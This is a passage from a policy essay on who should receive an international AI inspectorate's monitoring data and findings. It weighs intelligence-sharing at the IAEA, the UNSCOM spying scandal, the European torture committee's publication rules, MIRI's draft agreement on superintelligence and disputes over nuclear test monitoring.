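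In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international organisation can ease this dilemma if it can receive, analyse and act on intelligence without circulating it widely. The government with the source could then tell a few cleared officials, who could send inspectors to the site or question the state without saying where the tip came from.

Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA once the agency had become better at protecting it. The number of undeclared nuclear facilities also fell. Their evidence was new data on intelligence disclosures and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation.

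The first result is more persuasive than the second. The IAEA began to expand its handling of intelligence after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Around the same time, the Cold War ended, commercial satellite images improved and the agency gained new inspection powers, any of which could have reduced the number of secret facilities. Researchers also cannot count facilities that nobody has discovered or suspected.

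Governments may withhold what they know even if an inspectorate protects it better. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building in Syria that it believed to be a nuclear reactor. The IAEA had by then been receiving intelligence for more than a decade, but Israel and the United States chose not to tell it about the building before the attack. The United States briefed the agency only in April 2008, and its Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, criticised both the delay and the bombing. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

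An AI inspectorate would probably depend on tips more than the CTBTO does, because a hidden training run leaves little trace outside the data centre. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that effective verification depends on intelligence sharing, even though sharing creates risks for both the agencies that provide intelligence and the organisations that receive it. If an automatic release rule covered everything the inspectorate received, it would therefore be self-defeating, because governments would stop sharing intelligence with the inspectorate.

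The inspectorate could instead keep the tip secret and release only what its own inspectors and instruments found. This would protect some sources better than others. If inspectors went straight to an unmarked, unregistered warehouse, the host government would suspect a tip even if the final report contained only chip counts. The inspectorate could make the tip less obvious by visiting several sites, some at random, though it would need the staff and the legal right to do so.

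Carnegie and Carson point out that sharing intelligence confidentially gives well-informed states a subtle form of leverage and conflicts with international organisations' commitment to openness. A government with good intelligence could report its rivals' violations and stay silent about its friends'. The other parties would see a series of accurate findings without knowing what was missing. China and Pakistan raised a similar concern about national intelligence in the test-ban negotiations, and confidentiality does not address it.

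*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) extends the argument to trade and investment, where companies may hold commercial secrets that would help to prove a violation but would also help their competitors. For an AI inspectorate, a chip maker's sales records could be as useful as a satellite image, and the chip maker would likewise want them kept confidential.

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a study of nuclear non-proliferation, Carnegie and Carson also argue that publicising violations can weaken international rules rather than strengthen them. Publicity raises the known rate of cheating, so other states may conclude that few governments comply, and it makes each violation look more threatening to the violator's rivals. They argue that governments that enforce the rules understand these dangers and so publicise violations selectively.

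A government that learned of a rival's 4 × 10²⁵-operation training run might abandon the cap too instead of asking the council to enforce it. Pressing the violator privately could sometimes prevent that. But someone would have to decide which violations to keep quiet, and the most powerful states would have the most influence over that decision. Keeping some findings secret may prevent an occasional panic, but it would also make the inspectorate's silence somewhat less reassuring.

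### Spying in Iraq

Supporters of confidentiality often cite the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission borrowed staff, equipment and surveillance flights from governments. Iraq repeatedly accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying for the United States and Israel.

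In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq to collect intelligence for its own purposes. In March, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay system for UNSCOM's remote cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, accused the United States of taking over intelligence work that UNSCOM had begun. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied for any government.

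American officials anonymously confirmed the outline of the story to reporters. The claim that the United States used UNSCOM as cover is therefore well supported, but many details rest on press reports and former inspectors' accounts. Critics also claimed that information from the inspections helped American and British forces choose targets for their bombing of Iraq in December 1998. This is harder to verify, because the two governments had other sources and have not published a full account of how they chose them.

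The newspaper reports cannot have caused the loss of access, because Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998 and the inspectors had left just before the bombing. But the reports made it easier for Iraq to refuse to let the inspectors back in. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, was willing to receive intelligence but insisted on giving none in return. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they left.

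The UNSCOM scandal arose from one government's secret access, so it is also an argument against giving a powerful state privileged access to inspection data. Equal distribution would have removed that privilege, but also given every government whatever the cameras recorded. Neither a confidentiality rule nor a release rule would have exposed equipment that UNSCOM did not know about.

### Iran's complaints about the IAEA

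Iran has complained for years that confidential IAEA reports appear in the press, and news agencies do often quote the restricted quarterly reports on the day the Board receives them. But dozens of diplomats can read the reports by then, so a leak does not show that IAEA staff were responsible. The leaked reports also contain much less detail than the measurements behind them.

Iran has made the more serious accusation that the IAEA helped Israel identify nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Attackers killed several Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012 and another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020, and Israel openly killed more in its June 2025 attack. No public evidence establishes that the IAEA supplied their names. Israel could have used other sources. The Security Council had named Fakhrizadeh in a public sanctions list in 2007, and Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear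 documents from Tehran in 2018.

Shortly before the 2025 attack, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and said these showed that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, had worked closely with Israel. Independent experts have not confirmed that the documents are authentic or that they support the accusation. In May 2025 the IAEA told its Board that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran denied this. If the IAEA was right, an inspected state had obtained information that could help it prepare for inspections.

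Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July 2025. The alleged leaks were one of its grievances, but Israel and the United States had just bombed its nuclear sites, and the Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel's attack began. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Iran ended that agreement in November, after another Board resolution. This sequence doesn't show how much access the agency lost because of the alleged leaks alone.

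The two disputes do show why inspected states might fear that their data will help an attacker. An AI inspectorate's chip register would list the locations of a country's most important data centres, and its other records could show which power lines and cooling systems each site depended on. Sending this material to all parties would give it to governments that might one day want to destroy those sites. A finding that a company had exceeded a training cap would be less useful to a military planner if it left out these details.

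### A test from Europe's prisons

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) offers a rough test of whether inspectors lose access when their findings are published. Its members visit prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its founding treaty gives it unlimited access to these places and the right to interview detainees in private. After a visit, it sends the government a report, which stays confidential unless the government asks for publication.

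Governments can also agree to publication in advance. According to the Council of Europe's *Denmark agrees to automatic publication of reports*, a state usually does this by sending the committee a letter requesting publication of all future reports and government responses. The state can still delay publication in exceptional cases. Moldova was the first state to agree, after the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for automatic publication in 2011. Denmark became the ninth in 2018, and San Marino the eighteenth in 2025. The United Kingdom and Latvia followed in January and February 2026, bringing the total to 20, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026).

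Most other governments also publish their reports. The CPT's *12th General Report* (2002) recorded that 91 of the 129 reports drawn up by then, or 71%, were public. By the end of 2025, the committee had sent 546 reports to governments, and 500 of them, or 92%, were public. Russia accounted for half of the 46 unpublished reports. Current member states that had accepted automatic publication by that date had published 98% of their reports, and the others had published 95%, so the procedure may affect when governments publish more than whether they do. Publication under the ordinary rule can take many years. In October 2026, the CPT (2026) published reports on visits it had made to Türkiye in 2018 and 2021.

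There is no sign that automatic publication has reduced the committee's access to prisons. It made a record 22 visits in 2025, including to Austria, Denmark, Moldova and Ukraine, which had all accepted the procedure. But this is weak evidence, because all member states must admit the committee under the treaty, and those that volunteered for automatic publication may have had the least to fear from it.

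Azerbaijan is a harder test, because the committee published a report against the country's will. The committee can issue a public statement, by a two-thirds vote of its members, if a state refuses to cooperate or to improve the situation. It did so in July 2024, citing Azerbaijan's "outright refusal" to cooperate, and released its full report on a 2022 visit the same day, according to the Council of Europe's *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan* (2024). Azernews (2024) reported that a spokesman for Azerbaijan's foreign ministry called publication without the country's consent "unfair, unjustified, and legally questionable".

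Azerbaijan objected strongly to publication but still admitted the committee's inspectors. In September and October 2025, the CPT visited 15 sites there, including the State Security Service's detention centre in Baku, and senior officials held talks with the committee in April 2026. One case cannot show that forced publication is harmless, and officials can admit inspectors without being candid with them.

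Russia left the Council of Europe's anti-torture treaty even though it had kept confidential 23 of the 27 reports that the treaty's committee wrote about it. It announced its withdrawal in October 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026. The Council of Europe had already expelled Russia in 2022, so its departure is weak evidence about the effect of publication. A supporter of confidentiality could reply that the committee made 30 visits to Russia between 1998 and 2021, and might have made fewer if Russia had expected every report to become public. But outsiders cannot judge what the visits achieved, because most of the reports remain secret.

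The committee itself has not asked for compulsory publication. *25 years of the CPT* (Xuclà, 2017), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly, called confidentiality an asset in the committee's work with governments, though it urged more states to accept automatic publication and proposed letting them delay a report by up to six months. It also described how Georgia requested publication of a report on a 2009 visit to Abkhazia, a breakaway region its government does not control. The committee concluded that premature publication had not helped its dialogue with the authorities who ran the region's prisons.

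There is less evidence on candour. The committee's figures cover visits and reports, but not how openly officials speak or how many problems they admit. A prison director who expects publication might say less to inspectors, but might also take the visit more seriously, knowing that journalists and members of parliament will read the report. The Council of Europe cites wider debate as an advantage of automatic publication.

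Data centres differ from prisons in ways that make this a limited test. A report on overcrowded cells may embarrass a government but gives rivals nothing to copy, while a report on a training run could reveal how a company trains its models or how much computing power a state has. Prison reports also concern a government's treatment of people within its own borders, whereas a breach of an AI agreement could alter the balance of power between states and give rivals a reason to retaliate. The secrets would often belong to a company rather than to the government that had agreed to release them. Unlike a prison governor, that company could lobby against inspections or move sensitive work to a country outside the agreement.

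The comparison with the CPT is closer for short findings than for raw monitoring data. The CPT can publish its conclusions about a prison without releasing its interview notes or detainees' names. An AI inspectorate could similarly report an undeclared training run without releasing the logs, if technical methods can protect the secrets in them. The experience with Azerbaijan suggests that governments may tolerate the release of unwelcome conclusions when a treaty obliges them to admit inspectors, but it gives no reason to think they would also tolerate the release of logs, hardware designs or intelligence tips.

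## The case for full access for the United States and China only

Sending registers and logs to only two governments would be less risky than sending them to every government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has drafted an agreement of this kind to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles and the reasoning behind them in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as an example.

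The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Each party would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips into a declared site. An AI inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it "receives or generates", including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and chip registers, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" any of it. No other party has this right. France, for example, would have to update its chip register every 90 days, listing the location, type and quantity of its chips and, where available, their serial numbers. The United States and China would receive that register, but France would have no right to see theirs.

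The clause sets no deadline and does not require the two powers to receive material at the same time. A head who wanted to favour one of them could send it a finding a week before the other without violating the agreement's wording.

### Who controls the technical body

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, although it could later admit others. The council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them early. It would also set the budget, which its members would fund. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

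Neither power alone could therefore dismiss the Director-General, but either could refuse a second term. A Director-General who wanted to stay would have to satisfy both. This discourages favouring one over the other but gives the Director-General no reason to consider anyone else's interests.

The council must also agree unanimously to any challenge inspection of a suspected site. The draft does not exclude a suspected council member from the decision, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. If the council approved one, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours but could still object to individual inspectors.

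*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recommends that unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically, rather than waiting for a state to request them, because states have in the past failed to request challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator.

The two powers would have their own sources of information besides the technical body's staff. A company in any member state would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before starting a training run above 10²² operations. The two governments would also interview researchers and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A Director-General who tried to hide something from either government would therefore often have to hide it from that government's own people too.

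### Unfiltered access and the duty to protect secrets

Article X also requires the technical body to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. Challenge inspectors must take "absolute care" of the inspected party's sensitive information and pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. These duties are hard to reconcile with a ban on filtering.

They could be compatible if they applied at different stages. Inspectors would decide on site what was pertinent, and whatever they sent to the technical body would then go to both capitals unedited. In the invented data-centre case, the inspectors could report the undeclared job without describing the company's training method. Other parts of the draft support this reading. Inspectors at training sites may not take away data or storage devices, and the commentary recommends collecting as little sensitive information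 as possible.

But this would give inspectors the discretion that Article X takes away from the Director-General. An inspector under pressure could leave out a damaging record by calling it irrelevant, and neither government would have the original to compare with the report. The technical body would also protect secrets only from the other parties and the public. An American developer would probably worry most about Chinese competitors, and the duty would give it little protection from them once the information had left the site.

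The draft contradicts itself in places. Under Article XIII, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But Article X gives two of those parties everything the technical body receives, and that body may request finished models as well as copies saved during training. The draft does not specify which article prevails.

Intelligence tips create a more dangerous conflict. If France told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data centre, Article X would require the technical body to pass the tip to China. A Chinese engineer who reported the same site would be at risk too. The technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it may not withhold anything from Beijing. The draft would allow the engineer to avoid this conflict by going directly to another government. Governments would probably keep their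 most sensitive intelligence to themselves, as opponents of automatic release predict they would under equal distribution.

Intelligence services commonly forbid a recipient to pass on shared information without the source's permission, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body could adopt a similar rule. Article X, as written, would not allow this. An exception for the identities of sources and for intelligence supplied by governments would remove most of the conflict, but it would also let the technical body legitimately withhold some information.

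### Why only two governments

The paper's main reason is distrust. It predicts that each power will assume the other is hiding chips, and that both "will require independent verification founded on their own analysis". Each would therefore run its own verification effort, using its intelligence agencies as well as the technical body's records. A summary written by the technical body's staff would be less convincing, because neither government could tell what the staff had left out.

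Rivals have exchanged raw data before. Scher and colleagues point out that under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment and information needed to read it. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the proposed agreement to defensive coalitions that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

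Another argument is that control of the agreement should reflect who has power over AI. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so the agreement would fail if either stayed out. A small council could also change the rules quickly.

Secrecy is a better argument than distrust for limiting full access to the United States and China. Two governments are less likely to leak a file than sixty, and each would hold equally sensitive records about the other, so each could retaliate if the other misused what it received. Distrust explains why the two powers need full access, but not why other parties should have less. India or Japan might be just as unwilling to rely on a summary, and giving them the records would not stop American or Chinese analysts from using the same records.

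That mutual deterrence would not protect the remaining parties, which would hand over their records and receive nothing comparable. The authors acknowledge that other major powers will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Taiwan would be an especially difficult case. Its chipmaker TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the authors hope Taiwan will accept inspections through a separate arrangement. If Article X applied there, China would receive everything the technical body learned in Taiwanese factories, a possibility the commentary on Taiwan does not discuss.

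### Who inspected whom in earlier treaties

Arms control offers some precedent for two powers relying on their own inspectors. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in a database kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out inspections under 26%, and an existing outside body did so under 21%.

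Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same 99 mechanisms but report that institutions carried out the inspections under 47.4% of the multilateral ones. The figures are consistent, because the percentages imply that treaty bodies handled ten of the 38 multilateral mechanisms and outside bodies eight, for a total of 18, or 47.4%.

The number of agreements is harder to reconcile. Chennery and colleagues count 31, Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, and neither explains the difference. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify* also uses data from 31 agreements, which suggests that 33 may be a mistake. The percentages do not depend on which number is right, because they count mechanisms, not agreements.

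MIRI's draft combines features of bilateral and multilateral treaties. Under the bilateral Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two parties inspected each other. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Under MIRI's agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would work in every member state that trained models above the monitoring threshold. The multilateral figures are therefore the more relevant comparison, and they are almost evenly split between parties and institutions.

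Institutions were also responsible for inspections in 9 of the database's 13 challenge mechanisms, in which one state challenges another, but in only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a permanent institution for AI, partly because governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. However, the database does not record who received the results, so it cannot show whether two-power access has worked better than wider distribution.

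### The treaty text with an international agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Many of its articles closely match those of the November agreement, but it would give the United States and China a smaller role relative to other countries. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a much larger council.

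| Provision | November 2025 agreement | ISIA treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China, with room for others | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Appointing or recalling the head | Consensus | Two-thirds majority |
| Challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Budget | Council members pay | All parties pay |
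| Information about declared training runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays within the agency unless it finds a violation, when all parties receive enough to judge for themselves |
| Other records | The United States and China receive everything | No state has a right to everything |

The ISIA text would keep a country's lawful training runs private, even from the United States and China. If the agency found that a declared run broke the treaty, every party would receive evidence, including states with no seat on the council. *Article X* of the text includes the same duties to protect secrets and pass on only relevant information, but no clause on American and Chinese access.

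This still falls well short of equal distribution. The parties would receive nothing until the agency determined that a violation had occurred, so a powerful state could try to prevent that determination. The draft also doesn't say whether the staff or the council would make it. The duty to inform everyone covers only declared training runs, so it would not apply to the undeclared job in the invented case. If the agency's staff overlooked or hid an American violation, China would have no right to the records it needed to find out. The November agreement gives that right to China but not to the other parties.

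### Three ways to hide a finding

Suppose the data centre in the invented case is in the United States and the technical body has found the undeclared job of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, forty times MIRI's cap.

The United States might first try to hide the finding from China. Article X largely prevents this, because the technical body must send China both the finding and the records behind it. Even if American pressure had weakened the finding's wording, Chinese analysts could repeat the calculation from the meter readings and network traffic. But Article X covers only what the technical body already has. If proving the violation required a challenge inspection at another American site, the United States could veto that inspection. The Director-General could also delay sending the records, since the draft sets no deadline.

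The United States could no longer hide the finding from everyone once China received the material. China would then decide whether the rest of the world found out, because the draft neither requires it to tell the other parties nor forbids it from doing so. It might publish the finding, or it might offer to stay silent if the United States overlooked a Chinese violation. If China did accuse the United States, other governments would hear the claim from a rival and would have no right to check the technical body's records. China could make the accusation more credible by releasing digitally signed readings.

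The earlier formula shows how much less reassurance the other parties would get. With a 10% prior chance of an American violation and an 80% detection rate, China could lower its estimate to 2.2% when it received no finding. If other governments believed that China passed on only half of the findings it received, its silence would lower their estimate to about 6.3%. If they believed it passed on none, their estimate would stay at 10%.

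Article X offers no protection if the two powers agree to hide a finding from third states. They might do this because both had exceeded the cap, or because inspectors had found a dangerous capability that both wanted to study before anyone else learned of it. The rest of the agreement would make concealment easier, since they would be the only parties entitled to the records and would together control the Director-General's job and budget. They could also amend the agreement without the other parties' consent.

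Third states would have a few ways to learn about the violation. Any party could raise a concern, which the accused state would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the party could ask the council for help. The council would have to supply "appropriate information", but the United States and China would decide what was appropriate. They could also invite selected governments to council meetings and give them sensitive information, and could use this access to reward friendly states. An employee who knew about the run could report it to any government.

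The Director-General could also inform all parties or the public after judging that this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. Either power could veto that decision, but the draft does not require the Director-General to wait for a possible veto, so a Director-General willing to lose the job could release the finding first.

An American-Chinese pact would be harder to maintain under the ISIA text, which would give the two countries only two of the council's fifteen votes. Eight of the other thirteen members could order a challenge inspection over both countries' objections, if they were willing to resist pressure from them.

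## How equal data access has worked in nuclear test monitoring

Governments argued about suspected nuclear explosions long before the CTBTO existed. The course of those arguments has depended a great deal on who held the evidence.

| Event | Main evidence | Who could examine it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Flash over the southern oceans, 1979 | Light sensors on an American satellite | The US government and scientists it chose |
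| Tremor in the Kara Sea, 1997 | Seismic records from several countries | Seismologists in and outside government |
| Missile accident at Nyonoksa, 2019 | Air samples from stations in Russia | All the test-ban treaty's signatories, until some stations stopped transmitting |
| Alleged test at Lop Nur, 2020 | A seismic station in Kazakhstan | All the signatories, and independent seismologists |

### The Vela flash, 1979

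At 00:53 GMT on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave heats the surrounding air until the air glows and hides the fireball. The shock wave then cools enough to let the fireball's light through. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect this pattern, and they had recorded it in dozens of known tests.

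The Carter administration kept the detection secret until ABC News reported it about a month later. According to a declassified National Security Council paper from that October, the intelligence agencies had high confidence that a small nuclear explosion had taken place. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel. A confirmed Israeli test would have been awkward for President Carter, who had brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt six months earlier, and might have required him to impose sanctions.

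The White House asked Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel of outside scientists. The satellite carried two light sensors of different sensitivity, and their readings had kept a fairly steady relation to each other in earlier explosions. This time they diverged during the second flash, which suggested to the panel that the light came from something close to the satellite. A small meteoroid might have struck the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. Other evidence also supported this conclusion. Air Force planes had collected no radioactive debris, and a New Zealand laboratory withdrew its report of fresh fallout.

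Scientists elsewhere in the government disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it traced to the area around the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa, and took them as evidence of an explosion. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency also favoured a nuclear test as the explanation. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980, three months before the panel reported, that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a weapon. He did not publish the entry until 2010.

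Outside researchers took decades to mount a detailed challenge. In two articles titled *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017 and 2018), Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright used declassified papers to argue that the ageing satellite could have produced the mismatch between its sensors. They also pointed to radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn, which would fit fallout carried east by the wind. Their case is strong, but the government has never released the Naval Research Laboratory's full study, so outside researchers cannot reanalyse the underwater evidence from the original recordings. Israel has never confirmed or denied a test.

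This doesn't prove that Ruina's panel shaped its conclusion to suit the White House. Its members included some of the country's best physicists, and the mismatch they noticed was real. But the government with the most to lose from a nuclear finding also chose the reviewers and decided what everyone else could read, so even an honest review left people suspicious. Sharing the data equally might not have settled what caused the flash, but it would have let other governments' physicists test the meteoroid theory in 1980.

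### The Kara Sea tremor, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies had noticed activity at the test site that month. The United States asked Russia for an explanation, and at the end of August The Washington Times reported that American officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia said the tremor was an earthquake.

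President Clinton was about to ask the Senate to ratify the test-ban treaty, so his administration had little to gain from catching Russia cheating. The treaty's opponents could argue that Russia was cheating if the tremor was a nuclear test, or that nobody could verify the ban if experts could not tell whether it was one.

Seismologists outside the government could work on the problem at once because they had their own records. They compared arrival times at several stations and placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. They then looked at the types of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia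 University reported in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (October 1997) that the tremor looked like an earthquake.

A weaker tremor followed a few hours later. Gibbons and Ringdal (2005), of the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR, compared recordings of the two from Amderma, the closest station, on Russia's Arctic coast. The wave patterns matched closely, which suggests that the tremors came from almost the same place and involved the same kind of movement, as expected of an earthquake and its aftershock. Explosions can set off small tremors too, so the match supports the earthquake explanation without proving it.

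In early November, after consulting a panel of outside experts, the CIA announced that the event was almost certainly not nuclear and had nothing to do with the activity at the test site. It added that seismic data alone could not show with certainty whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The American government took eleven weeks to give up the suspicion, which its officials had aired in the press.

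The Kara Sea episode is good evidence for open data but weaker evidence for a rule that gives data only to governments. The scientists who corrected the officials relied largely on research stations whose recordings anyone could obtain. A researcher who had only CTBTO data could not have published such a rebuttal so freely under the confidentiality contracts the organization now uses. The correction also did not win over the treaty's opponents. The Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999, and *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, lists doubts about verifying a ban in Russia and China among the reasons.

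### The silent stations, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion killed several people at a Russian military test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Russia's atomic energy corporation said only that the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California suspected a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that they had found a nuclear cargo ship near the site.

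The CTBTO's radionuclide stations could have helped to identify the device, because a reactor, a bomb and an atomic battery each leave a different mix of radioactive isotopes. But some of the Russian stations stopped transmitting two days after the 8 August accident. According to Webb, only two of the seven were still sending data by 13 August, and two more had resumed by 20 August. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* reports that four stations stopped transmitting, not five, starting with Kirov and Dubna in European Russia, followed after 13 August by stations in the Altai region and Yakutia.

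The order in which monitoring stations stopped working matches the path of the radioactive cloud. According to Meduza, the wind carried the cloud over European Russia and then towards Siberia. Stations away from its path, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, kept working. Russia's Defence Ministry ran both the missile test and the monitoring stations.

Russia first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov then argued that sending data was voluntary and that the CTBTO had no mandate to investigate weapons development. The claim that sending data was voluntary had some legal basis because the treaty was not in force, but Russia would have had little reason to make it if the network had simply broken down.

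Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated that it was extraordinarily unlikely for five of the stations to go offline independently within days of each other, and even less likely for this to happen just after a nearby radiological accident, according to Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*. As an invented example, if each of seven stations were offline 5% of the time and their faults were unrelated, at least five would be offline on the same day only about once in 166,000 days.

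Such a calculation rules out bad luck but not an innocent shared cause, for example a fault in a link that all the stations use. Every certified station in China stopped sending data in 2018, and transmission resumed only in August 2019. A CTBTO spokesperson connected the resumption with talks about contracts for running the stations. But the US State Department's 2020 compliance report criticised China for blocking the CTBTO's access to its sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM. In the Russian case, the match between the shutdowns and the path of the cloud is more incriminating than the odds against coincidence.

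Governments could see the gap because the stations normally send data every day and every signatory can see what arrives. The head of the CTBTO could not have hidden it from them. The public found out because Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, confirmed the outages to journalists and shared a simulation of the cloud's likely path. Russia accused the organisation of meddling by giving information to the public. A more cautious head could have said nothing and left it to governments to tell the press.

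Zerbo also announced that two of the stations were working again and sending the missing data. Kirov and Dubna were still offline when Meduza published its account. A station that loses its connection can store its signed readings and send them later, but it has no readings to send if someone has switched off its air sampler. Late data are also much less useful in a crisis.

The silence kept some details from other governments but did not hide the nature of the accident. Russia's own weather service reported finding strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in the nearby city of Severodvinsk on the day of the explosion. Pollack explains that these isotopes confirm nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, which an atomic battery does not use. Half of any barium-139 decays in under an hour and a half, so the fission must have been very recent. In October, Thomas DiNanno, an American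 diplomat, told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile. The isotopes were too few to show how the engine worked, which the Defence Ministry may have most wanted to keep secret.

### The accusation over Lop Nur, 2026

The accusation against China also came from DiNanno. On 6 February 2026, by then an under secretary of state, he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

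The United States and China both had a motive to overstate their case. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a Chinese test would help justify doing so. China has signed the treaty and denies testing, so it would lose credibility if the accusation were true.

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, responded the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he said the monitoring system had picked up nothing at that time that looked like a nuclear test, and later analysis had not changed this. He also said the system can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

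The statement did not prove the accusation groundless, because Floyd had not ruled out an explosion smaller than 500 tonnes or one muffled by a cavity. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, still said that the statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026).

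On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the alleged test took place at 09:18 GMT and produced a signal of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. ThePrint reported that PS23, a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, recorded the signal. The station is about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from the test site.

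Floyd said in a second statement that day that the monitoring system had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could assess the cause with confidence from these data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

The two statements are compatible, since a tremor can be real without being identifiable as a nuclear test. But a reader of the first would not have guessed that the system had recorded anything. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change puzzling and suggests that American officials may have been in touch with the CTBTO's secretariat. A simpler explanation is that on 6 February Floyd was answering a claim about a whole day and yields in the hundreds of tonnes, while by 17 February journalists could ask about a particular minute.

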